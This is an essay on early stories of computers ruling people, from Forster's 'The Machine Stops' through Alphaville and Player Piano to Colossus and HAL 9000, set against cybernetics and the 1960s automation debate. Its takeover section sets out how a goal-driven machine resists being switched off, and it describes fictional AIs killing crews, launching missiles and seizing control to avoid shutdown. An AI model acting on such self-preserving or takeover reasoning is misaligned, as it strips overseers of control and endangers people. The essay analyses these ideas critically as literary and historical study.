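# Alphaville and other early stories of computers ruling people, 1909–1970

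## Alphaville and the fears about computers behind it

*Alphaville* is a 1965 science-fiction film by the French director Jean-Luc Godard about a city governed by a computer, Alpha 60. It is one of several stories, from E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) to the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which machines come to rule people. The stories explain this in two ways. On the submission view, people come to live and think as the machine requires, so it needs no will of its own. On the takeover view, people give a machine a task and real power, and it uses that power against the people it was meant to serve. Both ideas began outside the cinema. Before Godard started shooting, a mathematician, a Dominican priest and an American president had all publicly expressed worries about the new machines.

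### The film and its making

The hero is Lemmy Caution (Eddie Constantine), a secret agent from the "Outlands" beyond the city. BFI's *Godard's best film*, a review from autumn 1965, gives his arrival time as seventeen minutes past midnight, Oceanic Time, after a night's drive through "intersidereal space". Caution takes a hotel room as Ivan Johnson, a reporter for the newspaper *Figaro-Pravda*. He must find Henri Dickson, a missing agent, capture or kill Professor von Braun, and destroy Alpha 60, the computer von Braun built. The professor once went by the name Leonard Nosferatu, and people in the city keep telling Caution that Nosferatu no longer exists. Von Braun's daughter Natacha (Anna Karina) is one of Alpha 60's programmers. When Caution talks to her about love, she does not know what the word means.

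Alpha 60 controls every part of life in the city, including which words people may use. They hear its croaking voice, performed by a man who spoke through a mechanical larynx, wherever they go. Citizens who show emotion are publicly executed. In one scene, gunmen shoot condemned men, including one who wept when his wife died, as they stand on a diving board above a swimming pool. Young women then dive in with knives to finish killing them while the guests applaud politely.

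According to the critic Richard Brody, quoted in Sabzian's *Alphaville*, Michelangelo Antonioni suggested the theme of computers to Godard when the two met at the Venice festival in 1964, and Godard then visited computer firms in New York and France. He had first wanted to adapt Richard Matheson's vampire novel *I Am Legend*, but his producer, André Michelin, refused, and he knew that Brian Aldiss's *Non-Stop*, about a society living inside a spaceship, would cost too much. Michelin had Constantine under contract, so the computer film became a Lemmy Caution film. Constantine had already played Caution, a character created by the British thriller writer Peter Cheyney, in several films. BFI's *Jean-Luc Godard's dystopian sci-fi classic Alphaville turns 50* records that Godard thought of calling the film "Tarzan versus IBM".

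Godard shot the film in Paris in January and February 1965, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alphaville*, and built no sets. The city's new glass and concrete offices served as the offices of Alphaville, its ring road as outer space, and the headquarters of the state electricity company as the computer centre. Money may have been one reason, but Godard gave another. He said his hero comes from the 1940s, sees the present day and "can't believe it", whereas H. G. Wells had imagined society twenty years ahead. Watkin, in *Michel Serres and film 4*, a lecture on the film, takes the remark from Chris Darke's 2005 book *Alphaville*. It helps explain why Caution, a 1940s tough guy in a trench coat, looks out of place in the film's lobbies. It also means that *Alphaville* shouldn't be judged as a prediction. Godard was criticizing the France of 1965, and its planners in particular. He compared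 Alphaville to the *grands ensembles*, the huge housing estates then going up around French cities, and thought it an artist's duty "to set traps for the planners".

Not everyone took the complaint seriously. A critic for The New York Review of Books wondered in 1965 whether the film was social criticism at all or a "post-adolescent fantasy", and the reviewer who timed Caution's arrival was at first struck mostly by the film's pop art. But two French scientists, the mathematician Professor Kauffman and the computer developer Jacques Sauvan, thought it was close to reportage. *The Government is a Computer* (Jones, 2014) dates their comments in the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* to 6 May 1965, the day after the film opened in France. Both accepted the film's picture of a split between the people and the technocrats. Technocracy is government by technical experts who treat political questions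 as problems of calculation. Kauffman thought technocrats already turned voters into consumers, calculated the demand, and installed a government much as a company puts a washing powder on supermarket shelves.

The two men also remarked that Godard had modelled Alpha 60 on the Gamma 60, a large computer that the French firm Bull had announced in 1958. Andrew Utterson makes the same connection in *Tarzan vs. IBM* (2008). Bull built twenty of the machines, and one of its customers was Électricité de France, whose headquarters Godard used for the computer centre. Critics have inferred the connection from the number in the name and from the location. The inference is fairly good, though Godard may have chosen the building for its long corridors, without considering the computer in its basement.

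### Cybernetics and the governing machine

Kauffman's worry had a history in France that began with an American book. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to Christopher Johnson's *'French' Cybernetics* (2014), the publisher Enrique Freymann proposed over lunch in Paris in 1947 that Wiener write up his work on self-regulating machines and organisms. Wiener then had to name the field. He considered *angelos*, the Greek for messenger, but rejected it because of its association with angels, and chose a word derived from *kubernētēs*, the Greek for steersman.

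The steering works by feedback, using the result of one action to correct the next. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. During the war, Wiener had worked on a device to predict the flight of aircraft so that gunners could aim at where a plane would be. In theory, the same reasoning could also apply to controlling other things, such as a market or an electorate.

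Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican priest with a keen interest in logic, took the idea that far within ten weeks of the book's publication. His article appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, and its title referred to a new science and a step "towards the governing machine" (*la machine à gouverner*). Mathieu Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, quotes the article at length and points out how early it was. Almost no real computers existed anywhere in the world, and France had none. Dubarle worked from a list of devices, some real and some only planned: reading machines for the blind, machines that sort documents, gun predictors, machines to run a bank or the postal cheque service, and chess-playing machines. He thought they all gathered and processed information, and that the result could as easily be a decision as a piece of knowledge.

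A governing machine would do this for a whole society. It would collect figures on production and markets and hold a model of the population, including people's average psychological reactions and the effects of the government's own measures. From these it would work out several probable futures, using statistics of Wiener's kind and game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The government would then use these forecasts to choose its policy. Dubarle could see the attraction, since such a machine might make up for the evident inadequacy of politicians and their usual apparatus, "for good or ill, who knows?"

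Dubarle feared what would follow if the machine worked. Only the state would have both the complete data and the power to compute with them, so it would be the best-informed player in every field and the sole coordinator of everyone else's decisions. It would not need soldiers to win the game, because it could force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. Dubarle concluded that the world risked becoming one enormous city in which deliberate and conscious injustice was the condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses, and that any lucid person would find it worse than hell. He wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful state of seventeenth-century philosophy, was a pleasant joke by comparison.

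The two halves of that conclusion are compatible. A machine that plans with averages can deliver happiness on average, and Dubarle did not deny that most people might be content. The injustice is that no single person chose the plan or has any real chance of refusing it, and the planners know this. Greater skill at planning only makes this injustice worse. Dubarle's machine has no wishes and never rebels against the state, which owns and directs it. His article is an early statement of the submission view, but his citizens submit because resistance would fail, whereas the citizens of Alphaville have mostly lost the idea of resisting.

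The phrase soon spread. In September 1950 the Catholic-leaning review *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics, and its new editor, Albert Béguin, drew on Dubarle's article for an editorial called "The age of robots". Béguin foresaw an inhuman, Kafka-like city whose only joy would be to see everything running well, and he attacked technocrats who recognised no law except measurable efficiency. Dubarle, writing in the same issue, was much calmer than before. He told readers that the means for a scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In Triclot's reading, the people who knew about the machines then turned to limited problems in mathematics and decision-making, and left the political nightmare to essayists. If so, Godard continued a theme that Béguin had developed. Béguin's city strongly resembles Alphaville, but this is no evidence that Godard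 had read him.

### The automation scare in the United States

Americans worried instead about automation, the replacement of human work, including clerical and supervisory work, by self-regulating machines. By the early 1960s people were also using the word "cybernation" for automation directed by computers. On 9 March 1964, in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, President Lyndon Johnson (1964) wrote to Congress of "dislocations, loss of jobs, and the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty" and asked for a national commission to study the matter.

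Thirteen days later he received a memorandum whose signers thought a commission was far from enough. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal (who noted that he was in broad agreement, "though not entirely so") and two young activists, Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and cybernation, but was mostly about cybernation. The committee argued that industry was gaining almost unlimited productive capacity by joining the computer to the self-regulating machine, and that this capacity needed less and less labour. A durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.

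The committee noted that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and was around 15% for teenagers and about 30% for Black teenagers. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work and had none. The official figure was four million because the government did not count those who had given up looking. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee estimated that private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts. If cybernation now spread through services, as many experts expected, the committee believed private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. It warned that a permanent class of poor and jobless people was forming amid abundance.

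The signers wanted to cut the link between work and income and guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right, rather than slow the machines down. One sentence in the memorandum is much closer to Godard than the rest. In it, the signers warned that Americans who did not understand the technology might be allowing "an efficient and dehumanized community to emerge by default".

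The White House sent a courteous reply. That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The members included union leaders, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The commission rejected the idea that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete, writing that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

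The Commission reasoned that rising productivity reduces the hours of labour needed for the same output, while more people look for jobs each year. Unemployment therefore falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in the hours people work. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by just 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose from about 3% at the end of the Korean War to 5.6% at the end of 1960. Another 0.4% of growth a year would have prevented the rise. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Productivity growth had risen from 2% a year before the Second World War to 3.2% after it, but the Commission found no sharp break and attributed the unemployment to weak demand.

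This was a good answer to the forecast, especially the fall in unemployment. If spending can put people back to work while machines keep improving, the machines have not made them unemployable. The signers could reply that military and space budgets were sustaining employment, as they had already argued in 1964, but a job that depends on government spending still needs a person to do it. Their point about people who had stopped looking for work was harder to dismiss, since a fall in the official unemployment rate does not show what happened to them. The Commission also agreed that technology put particular workers in particular places out of their jobs, and it recommended public employment for the hardest cases and a minimum income for families.

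Godard made his film while this argument was still open, but unemployment plays no part in the story. The people of Alphaville have plenty to do but no longer have any say in why they do it. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* is the story in this report that deals with the loss of work, and it appeared more than a decade before the memorandum.

### What such stories already worried about

By the time of the film, many computers had appeared in science fiction, and many were in use in American business. In December 1962, the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1962) printed a table of nearly 12,000 installed machines by manufacturer. In the same issue, Marcia Ascher (1962) surveyed nearly thirty stories about computers in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*. Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, wanted to know what the writers feared.

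The fear that machines would rebel went back to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose people destroy their machines after a philosopher suggests that the machines may evolve consciousness and enslave mankind, and to an Ambrose Bierce story of the 1890s in which a chess automaton strangles its maker. In Ascher's view, rebellion "no longer seems to be a major theme", at least among writers. The public was perhaps less sure, as she quotes a local newspaper that reassured its readers that "one can always pull out the plug". She may have dismissed the theme too soon. According to the SF Encyclopedia, *Playboy* published Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the world's telephone network comes alive, in January 1964.

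More of her stories are about what people do with computers, or stop doing because of them. In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", people have forgotten how to multiply without a machine, and the man who rediscovers arithmetic on paper kills himself when he sees the military use for it. In "Graveyard of Dreams", people on a planet search for a lost computer that they treat as a god who can help with their troubles. In Asimov's "Franchise", a computer decides an American election by questioning a single voter, an extreme version of Kauffman's washing powder example. In "Sam Hall", a computer maintains a totalitarian state until its chief programmer tampers with the records and starts a revolution.

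Others worried about obedience. Computers carry out instructions literally, so a small omission can do great damage. In one story, a minor detail left out of a program throws an entire railway into confusion. In "Dumb Waiter", the system that runs a city's routine tasks obstructs citizens trying to come home three years after a war drove them out. In both stories, the harm comes from a machine doing its job, not from one turning against people. The more careful versions of the takeover view start from this kind of harm.

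Ascher herself worried about how decisions were made with computers. Defenders of computers often said that the machine only gathers and analyses information and that a human being decides. She replied that the human decision is often "merely a last obvious step", because whoever wrote the program had already settled which questions to ask and which facts were relevant. Her remark also applies to Dubarle's governing machine, since a minister who signs what it recommends does little of the governing.

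### The works in order

Of the five works compared with *Alphaville* below, only Forster's and Vonnegut's came before it. Godard therefore could not have borrowed from the later works, and a likeness between their computers and Alpha 60 does not by itself show that the later writers and directors borrowed from him. He is known to have drawn instead on the novels by Matheson and Aldiss that he could not film and on Orson Welles's *The Trial* (1962), which the BFI lists among his inspirations.

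- 1909: E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a short story about people who live alone in underground rooms while a Machine supplies everything they need.
- 1952: Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, a novel about an America in which machines and their engineers have left most people without useful work.
- 1966–69: *Star Trek*, an American television series whose travellers keep finding planets under the rule of a computer.
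- 1968: Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film in which HAL 9000, the computer of a spaceship, kills members of the crew.
- 1970: *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film from D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, about a computer in charge of American nuclear weapons.

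## The view that people submit to the machine: Alphaville, "The Machine Stops" and Player Piano

A machine can rule people without any intention of doing so. People give it a task because it does the task better or more cheaply than they can. In time they lose the skill or the tools to do it themselves, and switching the machine off becomes more dangerous than leaving it on. They rearrange other parts of life to suit it. Eventually they judge themselves and each other by what the machine can count or supply, and anyone who objects seems ignorant or ill. Yet each change can look sensible to the people who make it.

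In the submission view, a machine rules people when they depend on it and have lost any outside standard for judging it. A city depends on its sewers, but the sewers do not rule it, because residents can still say what sewers are for and complain when they fail. Godard, Forster and Vonnegut each imagined a different way of losing that standard.

### Alpha 60's control of language and thought

In Alphaville the loss begins with vocabulary. People in the city call the dictionary the Bible, and its contents keep changing. "Nearly every day, words disappear because they are forbidden," Natacha tells Caution, in a line that Cine-Real's *ALPHAVILLE (1965)* quotes. New words for new ideas replace the forbidden ones, which include "conscience" and "love."

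The city also has a rule that people should never say "why", only "because". Someone who asks "why" wants a reason, which may turn out to be a bad one, while "because" only connects an effect to its cause. An essay in Bright Lights Film Journal recounts how a head scientist tells Caution that the computer, Alpha 60, calculates chains of cause and effect, which the city then follows. Such a calculation might show what will happen if the city builds a road, but not whether anyone should want the road, and without "why" nobody can ask that. When Caution says that he is a free man, the scientist is confused.

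Alpha 60 also teaches that no one has lived in the past, that no one will live in the future, and that the present is the form of all life. A person who remembers that things were once different, or expects that they could be, can compare the present with something else. The authorities ban cameras for the same reason, according to Bright Lights Film Journal, yet officials barely react when Caution photographs everything around him. The critic suspects that the officials can no longer imagine anyone wanting a record.

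The people who run Alpha 60 understand it hardly better than the people it governs. They admit that most of its calculations are too complicated for a human mind to follow. Real computers of the period also had a reputation for mystery. Only a few specialists in each company dealt with the machine, and Morrison (2004), in *Becoming the Universal Machine*, notes that people called them a "priesthood". But those specialists knew what their computers were for. One system, for example, handled only airline reservations. The word "priesthood" fits Alphaville's scientists better, because they act on results they have to take on faith.

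The city first pushes people who still do not fit in to kill themselves. Dickson, the missing agent, explains that citizens learn to encourage misfits to commit suicide, and his own landlord keeps pressing him to do it. The state kills those who hold out, either at the swimming pool or in a cinema, where it electrocutes them during a film. Anyone who shows promise goes to a hospital for "normalizing" and may return to society if the treatment works.

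These executions are hard to reconcile with the view that people submit to the machine. If people had come to think as the machine requires, the city would not need a firing squad. The polite applause at the pool is better evidence of submission than the shooting. The condemned man who wept for his wife also casts doubt on the critic's claim that people can think only in the vocabulary available to them, since he grieved whether or not the dictionary had a word for it. It is more believable that deleting a word only makes a feeling harder to explain, defend or share.

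The same critic reads the film alongside *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) by Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who taught in the United States. Marcuse argued that people in advanced industrial societies were losing the ability to think "negatively", meaning to judge existing arrangements against something better. One of his examples is a factory worker who complains about conditions. Management treats the complaint as pointing to a fault in that factory, such as dirt or noise, and never as a sign that something is wrong with factory work in general. Natacha reasons in much the same way. When Caution asks her why people in the city look so sad, she answers that they lack electricity.

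The parallel with the factory is good, but it is the critic's own reading, not a source that Godard named. Others have linked the film to different thinkers. Robert Mazzocco, reviewing it for The New York Review of Books in October 1965, took Alpha 60's speeches for garbled pieces of the philosopher Stéphane Lupasco and of Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technological society. Valle Corpas (2018), in *Memento vivere o cómo escapar de Alphaville*, finds strong parallels with the Situationists, a group of radical artists and writers who attacked consumer society and also insulted Godard's films. With so many candidates, a likeness to any one of them is weak evidence of what Godard had read. Marcuse's account also fits the city's elite less well, because he thought that the powerful built one-dimensional thinking to protect themselves, whereas Alphaville's scientists seem as confined by it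 as everyone else.

Mazzocco's main complaint was that Godard relied on what he attacked. Godard rails against the "conditioned response", a reaction trained by repetition, as when Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal. But he also fills the film with references, including a close-up of *The Big Sleep* and a tribute to Dick Tracy and Flash Gordon as fallen agents. Mazzocco thought film lovers would lap these up like Pavlov's dog. He could have pressed the point harder, because Caution recites as the citizens do, defending the free mind largely with quotations from Pascal, Baudelaire and the poet Paul Éluard. Still, a viewer who recognizes a quotation can ask why it is there, as Mazzocco did, which the citizens of Alphaville have no way to do.

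### Forster's Machine and second-hand ideas

More than half a century earlier, *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) had described a submission at least as complete, without any computer. Forster's Machine is a worldwide system of tubes, wires, lifts, pumps and repair equipment. It has no mind, though his characters talk about what it wants or refuses. When Kuno, the story's rebel, asks to become a father, a committee turns him down, but the narrator remarks that his was not a type "that the Machine desired to hand on". This habit of describing a committee's decision as the Machine's wish is part of what Forster was satirizing.

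Kuno's mother, Vashti, lives alone in a six-sided underground room, like almost everyone else on earth. She has buttons for food, clothing, music, literature and a hot bath. When she says she feels unwell, medical equipment drops from the ceiling and takes her temperature. She knows several thousand people and sees them on a glowing plate. She also has the Book of the Machine, in which the Central Committee has printed instructions for every contingency, including which button to press if she cannot think of a word.

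The Machine provides everything for Vashti, but she has no say in how it does so. She would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world and changing one would mean vast alterations. It is easier to alter people, and the authorities examine each infant at birth and kill any that promise to be too strong, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in such a life. People have also long accepted the picture on the plate as "good enough", though it does not transmit fine shades of expression.

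The people in "The Machine Stops" have given up direct contact and come to dislike it. On an airship to see her son, Vashti looks down at the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, finds no ideas in any of them and covers the window. When an attendant reaches out to stop her from falling, she recoils. Later the respirators that let people visit the surface are abolished, and hardly anyone minds. Lecturers on the sea find that a talk compiled from other people's talks is just as stimulating. One of the most admired lecturers warns his audience against first-hand ideas. He recommends studying the French Revolution through a chain of ten thinkers, each reporting what the one before him thought, and predicts that a generation will eventually come that has got beyond facts.

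Someone who has been outside can compare a lecture about the sea with the sea itself. Once nobody goes outside, the lecturers can only check their claims against one another's, and a mistake they all share can last forever. Paul March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads "The Machine Stops" as a comment on people's shrinking ability to imagine a different reality and share it. Kuno keeps that ability because he exercises in secret, climbs an old ventilation shaft and sees the hills of Wessex.

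People next begin to worship the Machine openly, though Vashti has done so in private all along. Early in the story she checks that nobody is watching and, half ashamed, kisses the Book three times. Years later people say openly that the Machine feeds, clothes and houses them, and that it is eternal. They avoid the word "religion", and in theory everyone still agrees that human beings made the Machine. Anyone who rejects the minimum creed, "undenominational Mechanism", risks Homelessness, which means exposure to the outside air and death. By this time Forster's characters judge good and bad by the Machine, and "unmechanical" is a term of reproach.

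No tyrant makes people submit in "The Machine Stops". The Central Committee announces each change, but the narrator thinks it caused the changes no more than kings caused wars, and that it gave way to some pressure nobody could trace. The designers who understood the whole Machine have died, leaving full directions, and each successor has mastered a portion of them. The better people know their own part, the less they understand their neighbour's. They serve the Machine, Forster writes, with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When gasping noises creep into the recorded music, Vashti complains to a committee, which promises to forward her complaint in its turn, and after a while she hears the gasps as part of the tune.

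Critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*. The charge that it is fanciful is partly fair, particularly about that untraceable pressure, which Forster asserts but does not explain. Still, he gives enough detail for readers to work out an explanation. Abolishing respirators pleases the majority who never used them and removes the people most likely to object to the next change. Enough changes like this can produce a society that nobody chose.

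### Test scores and useful work in *Player Piano*

Kurt Vonnegut was closer to real machines than Forster or Godard. In the late 1940s he wrote publicity for General Electric, and GE reports that the job required him to visit the company's scientists and ask about their work. He said the Schenectady plant inspired his first novel, *Player Piano*. The engineers he met expected automation to replace more and more physical labour, and he could see their point. Miller's Book Review quotes him as saying that it was not vicious to have "a little clicking box make all the decisions", but that it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs.

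*Player Piano* (Vonnegut, 1952) is set in Ilium, New York, ten years after a war that America won by running its factories with almost no workers. The managers and engineers live near the machines on one side of the river, and nearly everyone else lives across it in Homestead. Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works, remembers how as a young engineer he helped to replace Rudy Hertz, a master machinist, by recording his movements on a loop of tape. The tape can now run a whole bank of lathes and turn out a thousand shafts without him. Rudy was flattered by the attention and still is. In a Homestead bar he puts a nickel in the player piano for Paul and marvels that the keys move as though a ghost were playing, but he doesn't see that his own recorded movements run the lathes in the same way.

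Vonnegut credits the idea to Norbert Wiener in the novel itself. When Paul's secretary admires a passage in his speech about how the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work, Paul tells her that Wiener said all that back in the 1940s. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warns office workers that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor" and can take over any job that consists of low-level judgments. The secretary wonders about a third revolution, in which machines devalue real thinking. Paul supposes that it has already begun in some specialized fields, and hopes not to live to see it finished.

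EPICAC XIV, the computer that does this thinking, fills thirty-one chambers of Carlsbad Caverns. It decides how much of everything the country can have, from refrigerators to door knobs, and at what price. It also decides how many engineers, managers and civil servants the country will need, what test scores separate useful people from useless ones, and how many of the rest the economy can support and at what pay. A national examination sorts people, and everyone's I.Q. is on public record at the police station. James Lasher, a chaplain who pretends to have an eighteen-year-old son to see how Paul reacts, says that six hundred candidates sat the examination for twenty-seven college places. Those who fail and have no other income can join the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks". Paul finds about forty of them standing around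 a small hole in a bridge while one man fills it.

Paul's wife, Anita, makes the best case for this society. When he tells her that the father in the bar all but blamed him for ruining his son's life, she asks whether the boy is starving. Nobody is, and the boy has a home, warm clothes and whatever else a dull job with a "stupid machine" would have given him. Paul can only agree with her. Lasher has a better answer. He says that Americans learned for generations to value themselves by competition, productivity and usefulness, and then the engineers took away their chance to be useful. He adds that the loss began before the jobs disappeared, when experts started claiming credit for what everyone was making. On this account, people already believed in the standard by which they now fail before the machines replaced them.

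In Player Piano, the people of Ilium submit only partly to the machines. The older men in Homestead once rioted and smashed machines, and the government jailed thousands of people for sabotage. They still resent the engineers. They also reject some conveniences. A fully automatic saloon that Paul Proteus helped design was nearly empty within a week, while a dirty bar with a human bartender opened almost next door and thrived. But few of them dispute that a person ought to be useful, so they have trouble saying what is wrong with a system that feeds them.

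It is harder to say who is in charge in Player Piano. A reviewer in 1952, reprinted by Book Marks, called the rulers "the oligarchy", and much in the novel supports this. Engineers and managers hold the good jobs, and a board drawn from industry plans the economy together with EPICAC. The elected President, a former television performer, reads out speeches that others have written. EPICAC works on facts that people give it and shows no sign of wanting anything. When a visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, kneels and asks it a sacred riddle, it only hums, and he dismisses it as a false god.

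But the engineers do not decide much either. EPICAC sets how many of them the country needs. Bud Calhoun, the cleverest inventor in Ilium, loses his job after designing a device that can do it. Paul runs the works, yet when Lasher asks him to find a place there for the boy, he replies that requiring a graduate degree is policy "and I didn't make it". The engineers seem to rule the people of Homestead, but by a standard that no engineer feels able to question. This arrangement is closer to Dubarle's governing machine, which the state owned and directed, than to Alpha 60.

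The mass idleness Vonnegut imagined had not arrived by the late 1960s, when American unemployment was low, and nothing on that scale exists in the United States in 2026. The unemployment rate is a poor test of the novel, however, because the Reeks and Wrecks have jobs, so Ilium's official rate would be low. A better test would be how many people do work that they or anyone else would miss. *Player Piano* has so far been more accurate about the kind of work at risk than about how many people would lose their jobs. As Miller's Book Review points out, artificial intelligence is now automating intellectual work, which is the third revolution that Paul dreaded. AEI's *"Player Piano" (Revisited) in the Age of AI* (2023) credits Vonnegut with foreseeing both artificial intelligence and income inequality, though this judgment concerns his themes rather than the number of jobs lost.

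### What people lose

Godard's citizens lose language, Forster's lose direct experience, and Vonnegut's lose useful work. Some of them can notice their loss more easily than others. The men in Homestead know exactly what they have lost and can talk about it. Vashti could find out what she is missing, but she would have to climb a shaft to do it, and she has learned to find the idea disgusting. Natacha no longer has the words to describe her loss.

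This creates a difficulty for the submission view. The more completely people submit, the less they can report any harm, and the more a reader has to rely on someone else's word that there is any. Each story has an outsider who provides it. Caution comes from the Outlands, and Kuno has been to the surface. The Shah keeps calling the Reeks and Wrecks *Takaru*, his people's word for slaves, even though his American guide repeatedly corrects him to "citizens". A contented citizen could fairly answer that these outsiders are only judging an unfamiliar life by their own habits.

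Forster deals with this best, because readers can see some of the damage in his story without a witness to point it out. As the passengers walk to the airship, a man drops his copy of the Book. At home the floor would have raised it for him, but here it stays where it fell. Instead of picking it up, he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him. The others go aboard, and Vashti treads on the pages.

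## The view that the machine takes power: HAL 9000, Colossus and Star Trek's computers

Forster's Machine rules mainly because people no longer want to live without it, but a computer in charge of nuclear missiles can rule without their support. On the takeover view, people lose control while doing something that seemed sensible. They give a machine a goal, such as preventing war, and let it act without asking permission, because a person would be too slow or might panic. They also make it hard to switch off, so that an enemy can't disable it. Anyone who then tries to stop the machine is an obstacle to its goal, which gives it a reason to resist even if the goal sounded harmless.

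This argument assumes that people left something they care about out of the machine's goal and gave the machine power they could not take back. It requires neither malice nor a broken part, so it is stronger than the old fear of rebellion, which depended on a reason for a machine to turn against anyone. Norbert Wiener made a related point in 1960 about machines that win by the wrong rules. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* comes closest to telling the whole argument as a story.

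### Colossus and the order to prevent war

The film, which Joseph Sargent directed from D. F. Jones's novel, opens with Dr. Charles Forbin alone inside Colossus, a computer that fills caverns under the Rocky Mountains. He switches it on with a hand-held control, walks out and seals it behind him. It has its own nuclear reactor and a moat of radiation to keep people away. The President then announces that the machine has been in charge of American defence since three o'clock that morning. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) reprints the speech, in which he praises Colossus for knowing no fear, hate or envy and promises that it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat". This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because Colossus decides what counts as a threat.

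Almost at once, Colossus displays a warning that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, though the CIA had noticed only signs of a large defence project. Colossus asks to be connected to Guardian. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), which quotes much of the film's dialogue, Forbin at first suspects a prank by his staff, because the request reads like an order and nobody programmed Colossus to give orders. The President eventually allows the connection, hoping to learn what Guardian can do. The two computers begin with elementary arithmetic, soon reach mathematics their designers cannot follow, and settle on an "inter-system language" that no human can read.

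Both governments now fear for their secrets and cut the link together. The computers demand it back. When the President tells Colossus to obey its superiors, it launches a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The link is soon working again, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames a meteorite. The President tells Americans that a missile test went wrong and that Colossus saved them. A radio bulletin puts the Siberian casualties at up to six thousand, whereas Sci-fi Interfaces writes of hundreds of thousands dead. The lower figure comes from the film itself, but the same bulletin repeats the false meteorite story.

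Colossus first uses force to protect its link with the Soviet computer, at a time when no enemy is attacking the United States. This could still follow from its instructions. If two computers control both arsenals and can talk to each other, neither side has to fear a surprise attack, so cutting the link makes war more likely. The film never states this reasoning, but the reasoning explains the missile launch better than anger does.

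Critics disagree about what happens to Guardian. Steve Anderson's essay *Colossus* says the American machine destroys the Soviet one soon after they merge their data, but the dialogue contradicts this. Once Colossus has a voice, it announces that it and Guardian are one and speak with "the voice of unity". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* also describes the two as a single entity at the end, and TCM's *The Forbin Project* says they become a new supercomputer. Destroying Guardian would have won the Cold War for the Americans, but the merger ends the war with both governments losing.

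The combined machine then starts to govern. It threatens Moscow to make Soviet agents kill Dr. Kuprin, Guardian's designer. It keeps Forbin under constant watch and sets a daily schedule for his meals and exercise. When programmers try to overload it, it orders them executed and their bodies left in view for a day. Finally, it takes over the world's radio and television and offers humanity a choice between a peace of plenty and "the peace of unburied death". It says it was built to prevent war and has done so. It admits to killing thousands but claims that this will save millions, and it promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease for anyone who obeys.

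The offer is hard to dismiss, as Sargent intended. According to Frame Rated's *COLOSSUS*, he wanted the audience to begin by fearing that computers would take over and end by fearing that they would not. Human leaders had brought the world close to nuclear war, and Colossus has made such a war almost impossible. But it weighs real deaths against deaths in a war that might never have happened, and nobody has the power to make it check its reasoning.

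The Next Reel's *Colossus* finds it most frightening that the machine does not malfunction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction instead says that Colossus develops ambitions of its own. Some evidence supports this. The machine's computing power grows about two-hundredfold after the handover, it tells Forbin that it has progressed beyond what he designed, and it wants a new complex on Crete, which would mean moving half a million people. But its aims are largely the President's. He said in his speech that peace had to come first, and he looked forward to an end to war, famine and suffering and to "the human millennium", a phrase Colossus also uses in its broadcast. A bigger computer would help with all of these aims. Colossus treats them as work to be done, though the President probably thought of them as hopes.

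Jones's 1966 novel makes the handover look less innocent. Before the announcement, its Forbin doubts that anyone should give a machine absolute military power, but the President, glad to be rid of the burden, brushes him aside. Jones also makes the merger of the two arsenals more brutal. When Colossus catches the Americans tampering with a warhead, it fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment. Colossus alone now controls both arsenals and can use either country's weapons against the other.

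### HAL 9000 and the secret orders

HAL 9000 runs one spaceship and never rules humanity. It still belongs with Colossus because the people aboard depend on it for air, doors and communications, so it can kill them with the ship's ordinary equipment. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake on the voyage to Jupiter while three colleagues hibernate. HAL reports a fault in a piece of communications equipment, but the two men find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window.

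HAL then kills Poole outside the ship and cuts off the life support of the three sleepers. As Anderson's *2001* points out, it does this without a word, and the audience hears only the warning signals beeping. When Bowman tries to get back in, HAL refuses to open the doors and tells him the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. The film shows all this clearly but leaves open why HAL made the original mistake, and whether it was a mistake at all.

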